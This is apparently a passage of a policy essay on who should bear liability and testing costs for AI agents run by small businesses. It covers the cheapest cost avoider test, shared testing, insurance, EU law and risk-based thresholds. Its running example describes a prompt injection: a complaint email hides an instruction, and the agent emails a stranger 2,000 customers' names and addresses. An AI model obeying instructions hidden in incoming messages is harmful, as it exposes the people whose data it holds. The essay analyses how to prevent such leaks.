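TAIP remains a proposal. The scores in the example are illustrative, and a working reference version is left for future research. Lupo and colleagues compared TAIP with 13 existing frameworks and found that only TAIP was ready for continuous use, but they designed the scale themselves and acknowledge that it could favour their method.

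The evidence for the AI testers is better, but it comes from simulated businesses with written policies. No one appears to have published a trial on small deployers' live agents. A host could run one cheaply. Testing 1,000 randomly chosen shops at $14 each would cost $14,000, and also giving 50 of them a 40-hour human audit would cost about $220,000. Comparing the two sets of results for those 50 shops would show how many faults the AI missed that the human auditors found.

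## Who should carry the burden

Even if an AI tester can check a shop's agent for $14, someone has to order the test, fix the faults it finds and compensate the people harmed by those it misses. The shop's owner is often not the best party to carry this burden. A standard test in the economics of accident law places the duty on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the least cost. For faults that many shops share, this is usually the company that hosts the agent. Owners should still answer for choices that only they make. Agents that people run on their own computers are the hardest case because no company hosts them.

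### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the test. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted the law to minimise the sum of three costs: the cost of injuries and of preventing them, the cost of spreading losses so that they don't ruin one victim, and the cost of running the legal system.

Under ordinary negligence law, a court asks whether the defendant should have prevented the accident. A well-known formula from a 1947 American judgment finds negligence when:

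cost of the precaution < probability of the accident × size of the loss

Courts often have trouble estimating these figures. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed that courts instead ask an easier question, which is who was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result. That party would pay even if it had not been careless.

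A court in Venice used similar reasoning in 2003, after a girl fell against a glass wall in her school's gym. The school could have fitted unbreakable glass, while the girl could have avoided the risk only by skipping the class. The lamp shop's customers are in much the same position, because they can't inspect the agent and can protect themselves only by shopping elsewhere.

### One leaked customer list

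Suppose the lamp shop's agent has a skill that exports orders to a spreadsheet. A stranger sends a complaint with a hidden instruction to attach the latest export to the reply, and the agent emails the stranger the names and addresses of 2,000 customers. At least five parties could have made this less likely.

| Party | What would have helped | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Keeping the full list out of the agent's reach | May not realise the danger |
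| Skill's author | Looking up one order at a time | May be an unpaid volunteer |
| Marketplace | Warning that the skill exports every order | Can't see the agent's other permissions |
| Host | Holding emails that contain many customers' addresses until the owner approves them | Some of those emails are legitimate |
| Model developer | Training the model to ignore instructions in incoming mail | Training doesn't stop every attack |

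An example with invented numbers shows how to use the test to choose among them. If 100,000 shops use the same host, and each has a 1% chance per year of a leak that costs its customers £2,000, the expected annual loss is £20 per shop, or £2 million in total. Two hours of each owner's time would cost £50 at the rate assumed for AIUC-1, so the owners would together spend £5 million to prevent £2 million of harm. If the host could stop 80% of the leaks with an email filter that cost £200,000 a year to build and run, it would prevent £1.6 million of harm.

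The host is therefore the cheapest cost avoider for an ordinary shop. But suppose one of its customers is a private clinic, where a leak would cost patients £50,000. The expected loss is £500 a year, which the filter reduces to £100. If two hours of the clinic owner's time would prevent the remaining leaks, the owner should spend that time as well.

A rule that made only the host pay would give the clinic's owner no financial reason to reduce the risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that bears no liability will tend to invest too little in preventing it.

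### What owners can answer for

Owners know their own business best. Only the lamp shop's owner knows the returns policy, which customers get special terms and whether a £60 refund is a mistake. The Cato Institute's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* uses this argument to defend AI companies, saying that a financial firm is much more likely than a model developer to be good at reducing the risk of breaking securities law, partly because it has a compliance team. The argument is convincing for a bank, but less so for the lamp shop, which has no such team.

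*How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) proposes a sensible compromise in which users' liability depends on how well they can understand the risk. A doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate and relies on it anyway should share the blame. By the same reasoning, the lamp shop's owner should answer for raising the refund limit to £500 after a clear warning, but not for a model update that nobody told them about.

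*Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests a similar division of responsibility. Account holders would be responsible when they give fraudulent instructions or knowingly override required warnings, while the agent's provider would be responsible for missing logs and for actions beyond what the user authorised.

Under both proposals, a host could avoid liability by showing warnings as often as ClawHub does, until owners click past them without reading. A warning should shift liability only if it is rare, specific and easy to act on.

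### Hosts and model developers

Fixing a design once is usually easier than asking every user to always be careful. *Principles for product liability with application to AI* makes this argument about user error, but says it often fails for malice because a malicious user can adapt to any design change. In the leak, though, the malicious person is a stranger, and the owner has no easy way to stop strangers from writing to the shop.

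Herbosch generally favours holding developers accountable because they choose the training data and safeguards and can spread the cost through their prices. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reviews earlier economic studies and finds that developers tend to be the least-cost avoiders, meaning they can prevent harm at the lowest cost. Operators can do less to prevent harm as a model becomes more autonomous or as the developer's knowledge advantage over them grows. The paper is about catastrophes, but the point about knowledge applies at least as well to a small shop that deploys an agent.

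Segal (2026) argues in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead* that when courts apply Calabresi's test to AI, they tend to blame the most visible person, such as a doctor or loan officer, who may have little control over the system. Segal would put liability on whoever is best placed to observe and manage risk across the whole system. This differs less from the older test than the title implies, since Hirschoff and Calabresi also looked for the party that could weigh the costs and act.

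For the lamp shop, that party is more likely to be the host than the model developer. *The Missing Layer*, by Fathom, a group that advocates independent verification of AI, reports from interviews with businesses that use AI that the leading AI companies mostly can't see which workflows their models are part of or whom they affect. A host sees the shop's permissions, skills and logs, and can compare them with those of thousands of other shops. But even the host doesn't know that the shop accepts returns for 30 days unless the owner has told it.

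It can also be hard to prove that a developer's carelessness caused a particular leak, because the attack might have worked against a better model too. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical cases, where a court can award the total harm multiplied by the probability that the carelessness caused it. If a standard safeguard would have stopped 60% of such attacks and the leak cost £2,000, a developer that left it out would pay £1,200. The court would still need a credible estimate of that probability, which might come from the kind of AI testing described above.

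The more serious objection to making hosts liable is that they would gain power over who can build and run agents. A host that pays for every leak might refuse small customers, ban outside skills or allow only its own, and call it security. Apple's dispute with vibe coding apps shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such decisions. *Delegation Rights* proposes making the platforms that agents connect to responsible for arbitrary exclusions, favouring their own products under the guise of security, and refusing access without giving reasons. Hosts should have the same duties. An appeal to someone outside the company would also help, though it would add to the cost.

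### Testing the shared parts once

Many of the agents on a host share the same model, software and popular skills, so an assessor can examine those once and check only what each shop has changed. Suppose a million agents run on ten hosts, use five models and draw on 1,000 common skills. The example below uses the earlier staff cost of about $109 an hour, and the hours are guesses.

| Work | Amount | Yearly cost |
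|---|---|---|
| Examine the hosts | 10 × 1,000 hours | $1.1 million |
| Examine the models | 5 × 2,000 hours | $1.1 million |
| Examine the common skills | 1,000 × 10 hours | $1.1 million |
| Test agents with unusual set-ups | 200,000 × $43 | $8.6 million |
| Total | | $11.9 million |

The host's software would compare each shop's permissions, limits and skills with set-ups that assessors had already tested, at almost no cost. If 80% of shops matched one, only the other 200,000 would need their own test. The total would be about $12 per agent, compared with $43 for testing every agent separately and $4,375 for a 40-hour human audit. The $43 includes the $14 AI test and the cost of having people check its false alarms.

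The saving depends heavily on the 80%, which is also a guess. The written instructions at a shop that matches a tested set-up can still misstate the shop's policies, and the cheap comparison would miss this.

The approach also assumes that parts that work separately will work together. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs an AI audit firm, says auditors of agents often have to test small components one at a time and then judge from the combined results that the agent is "probably safe to use". Brown considers this very difficult and does not see it as a solution. Assessors would also need to test common combinations of skills. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI, as summarised by Arthur Cox, complex and agentic systems are assessed as a whole.

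Buyers may also read too much into a result for one component. The investor Dave Garland told Fathom that AI vendors rely on the credibility of the models they build on. Garland compared this to calling a car safe because its engine is reliable while ignoring its faulty steering wheel. Buyers could make the same mistake with Lovable's certificate.

Shared testing works worst for people who run OpenClaw at home, particularly with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. If there are 20 popular models, 50 versions of OpenClaw in use and ten common ways of configuring it, there are 10,000 combinations before anyone adds a skill. With 500,000 installations, each combination would have an average of 50, too few for anyone to pay for a thorough test.

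A free program on the owner's computer could help by comparing digital fingerprints of the model, the agent software and the skills with a public list of tested versions. A match would show that an assessor had examined the same files. An altered model would match nothing on the list, and the program would have to inspect the agent's settings separately. The program would reach only owners who chose to run it, and they are probably the more careful ones.

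### Taxpayers and insurers

The $12 million a year could come from public funds. That is slightly more than the UK's grant of up to £7 million for Cyber Essentials certificates and support. Much of the benefit of checking agents goes to customers, who can't easily pay for it. Herbosch also sees a strong case for society to bear part of the risk of AI that has wider long-term benefits.

But a public scheme needs a budget every year, and New York City gave its enforcement agency no new money for its law on hiring tools. Paying for tests of commercial hosts would also subsidise companies that can afford to pay for the tests themselves. Public money would be better spent on things that no single company has a reason to fund, such as a free library of test conversations, the fingerprint program, and reviews of popular skills whose authors are unpaid. Once someone has written a test, another hobbyist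 can use it at almost no extra cost.

Insurance would put a price on risk without a new government programme. A careful shop could pay less than a careless one, and an insurer could refuse to cover an agent with no refund limit. For this to work, the insurer has to know how often agents cause losses. Suppose the average claim is £5,000. If 0.5% of shops claim each year, the expected cost is £25 per shop, but if 5% do, it is £250. An insurer with no record of past losses can't tell which rate is right, so it will probably charge near the higher figure or refuse cover.

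Knowing which model a shop uses wouldn't solve this. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) points out that the same model creates different losses depending on the customer, the task and what the agent can access. It proposes basing prices on monitored records of what an agent did for a particular customer. That makes sense for a company whose coding agent could delete a database, but for a lamp shop, monitoring might cost more than the premium, and the logs would contain customers' messages.

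According to Fathom, insurers avoid systems they can't see into or price, so cover is unavailable or prohibitively expensive. An owner therefore can't assume that an ordinary business policy covers an agent's mistakes, and should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy excludes them.

Some newer products attach insurance to the agent or to a certificate, so the insurer doesn't have to price each shop separately. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites the insured voice agent that ElevenLabs launched in February 2026 as an early sign that companies will sell AI work together with cover for its failures. It suggests a charge for each use plus a premium that rises as the task gets harder to verify. Lovable's insurance and the £25,000 Cyber Essentials policy are also bundled. A host could bundle insurance for its shops in the same way. Careless owners would then pay no more than careful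 ones, but the insurer could limit its losses by requiring low refund limits.

The Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* cautions that insurance "is not a ready-made lever" for spreading assurance, because insurance and assurance need many of the same foundations. It also says insurance mainly suits risks of legal liability, so insurance would do little about small losses that customers rarely claim for.

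### How EU law divides the duty

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The lamp shop's owner is therefore a deployer at work but not when using the same agent to plan a holiday. The July 2026 amendments kept this exclusion, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The main weakness of excluding personal use is that an AI system may affect people other than its deployer, a possibility noted in the European Commission's *Recital 13*.

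Deployers have different duties from providers, who develop a system and offer it or put it into service under their own name. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's model, the model and the agent are regulated separately, each with its own duties. The same person can be both the provider and the deployer of an agent. An owner who assembles an OpenClaw agent for their shop might be both, while one who rents an agent is normally just the deployer.

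The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, and Arthur Cox says a system's intended purpose decides whether it is high-risk. An agent that answers complaints about lamps is unlikely to be. Screening job applicants is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the owner could take on much heavier duties by asking the same agent to sort CVs.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices that have their own EU safety laws. It also made the rules easier for smaller firms:

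- Small and medium-sized firms can use a simplified form for their technical documents, which official testing bodies have to accept.
- All small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies can use a simpler quality management system. Previously only the smallest could.
- Providers and deployers have to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

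The simplified form and some other concessions now extend to "small mid-caps". *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), by ACT, a trade group that lobbied for this relief, describes these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover under €150 million. Most of the relief helps firms that build high-risk systems. A shop that rents an ordinary agent gains little because it already had few duties.

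The amended Act also requires companies that supply models or tools for a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on what information and technical access they will give. People who publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but developers of general-purpose AI models are not, even if the model is open. This division is reasonable because it spares volunteers who write skills from having to sign contracts with strangers, and companies that can train large models have the resources to handle the paperwork.

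Another of the Act's rules puts a duty on the providers of ordinary agents too. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains that providers of systems that interact directly with people, including AI agents, have a duty of disclosure. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). A company that rents out agents can build one notice for all the shops it serves, which is much cheaper than having every owner write one.

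Supervision is also partly centralized. If one company develops both the model and the agent, the EU's AI Office generally supervises it and can appoint independent auditors to help. National authorities supervise deployers outside that company. So the AI Office could examine a large host once, but a national authority would still have to find small deployers like the lamp shop.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and most of the rest apply from 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). For open-source software, the duties depend on a person's role. BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations* (2026) distinguishes manufacturers, who make money from their products, from projects that accept donations without making a profit. Stewards, typically foundations that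 support open-source projects, fall between the two. OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* quotes the Act's requirement that stewards adopt and document a cybersecurity policy. One steward can support several projects, so this requirement too assigns the work to an organisation that can do it for many others.

The new Product Liability Directive requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, regardless of fault, and now covers software, including AI, according to Covington (2025). It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. But Baird (2026) reports that in September only three member states had finished writing it into national law, and 12 more had drafts.

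The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) should make it easier to claim against the maker of a defective agent. It covers psychological harm and property damage of any amount, but a customer whose address has leaked may have suffered neither. The Directive still allows claims based on contract or fault, so this customer may still have to sue the shop. The shop's owner could then try to recover the money from the host, if the host's terms allow it.

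### Licensed verifiers and the demand for them

The government could not inspect every agent, and auditors chosen by their clients have a reason to be lenient. Some reformers want the government to set the required outcomes and private "independent verification organisations" to test AI systems against them. Fathom reports that bills to create such bodies have advanced in Virginia and Connecticut. If verifiers needed a licence, they could lose it for passing dangerous systems, which is a stronger penalty than a bad reputation.

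A verifier could test a random sample of a host's shops instead of every one. If 40 out of 400 failed, it could estimate that between 7% and 13% of all the host's shops had the fault. At $43 per test, this would cost about $17,000. The regulator could then require the host to reduce the failure rate and have the verifier test a new sample. This would make the shops' customers safer, although individual shops would not get a certificate.

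The AI assurance profession isn't ready for this yet. According to Fathom, it has no settled standards, no accreditation that clients can rely on and no clear rule on who is liable when an approved system causes harm. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible". Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN wants accreditors to supervise the firms that do the testing, because clients will always doubt the impartiality of a paid assessor.

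The accord that the White House and large AI companies released on 29 September 2026 has a similar gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that it calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them or what independence requires. Desai also warns that expensive assurance would shut out smaller firms. Both criticisms are fair, although Schellman sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who is qualified.

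More verifiers will not help if nobody hires them. The Partnership on AI says demand for assurance comes from regulation, liability or market expectations. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a financial incentive for companies to test for risks before release. This incentive should influence a host with a million shops, because even rare faults will produce regular claims. It will have little effect on the lamp shop, whose owner may never face a claim and whose customers don't ask for certificates. Rules that create demand should therefore apply mainly to hosts.

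### Which agents to leave unchecked

A check can cost more than the harm it prevents. Testing all 10 million accounts on Muse, Meta's personal agent, at $43 each would cost $430 million, and many of those agents presumably do little more than organise their owners' lives. Fees would also discourage people from experimenting, as fees did with small Gmail apps. Girish Nadkarni, the chief AI officer of a New York hospital group, told Fathom that using external auditors for every use of AI would be unworkable even there, and that auditors should concentrate on high-risk decisions.

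The case for exempting hobby agents is strongest when a mistake would hurt only the owner. It is weaker when an agent can message other people, because small harms from a million agents add up. An exemption should therefore depend on what the agent can do, not on whether its owner is a hobbyist.

The think tank interface proposes sorting agents by autonomy to guide courts and insurers. It draws an analogy with self-driving cars, for which UK law shifts liability from the driver to the manufacturer or software developer as the car takes over more of the driving. Autonomy is a good way to decide who should pay after an accident, but it doesn't reliably show which agents need checking, because an agent that sorts photographs unsupervised for a week is less dangerous than one that makes a single £10,000 payment.

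It would be better to look at how many people the agent deals with, how much money it can move, how sensitive its data is, and what it can do without approval. The thresholds below are only illustrations.

| What the agent can do | Check |
|---|---|
| Reads and drafts, but the owner approves every action | Safe default settings only |
| Acts alone, spends up to £200 a day and can reach data on fewer than 1,000 people | Automated check of settings |
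| Acts alone and exceeds either limit | AI tests after each important change, with a person reviewing failures |
| Acts alone on health records, or helps decide who gets a job or a loan | Human audit as well |

The highest row that applies to an agent should determine which check it gets. Averaging the factors would let a small refund limit cancel out access to medical records. The lamp shop's agent, which has access to data on 2,000 customers, would be in the third row. If the owner limited it to one order at a time and kept its spending under £200 a day, it would drop to the second row, so the owner could avoid a test by making the agent safer.

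Owners may try to evade any threshold, for example by running two agents with a £200 limit each, so the limit should apply to the shop's payment account and not to each agent. Someone other than the owner must also be able to see when an agent crosses a threshold. A spending limit is much easier to verify than the weight an employer gives a hiring tool's score, which New York City's law depends on.

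The company that holds the money or the data could also enforce the limits directly. A payment company could let any unchecked agent refund up to £200 a day and raise the limit once the agent passed a test, as in the payment provider model described for card data. This would work even for OpenClaw on a home computer, if the payment company knew that an agent was making the refunds. An agent using its owner's password would look like the owner, so payment companies would have to offer a separate login for agents and give owners a reason to use it.
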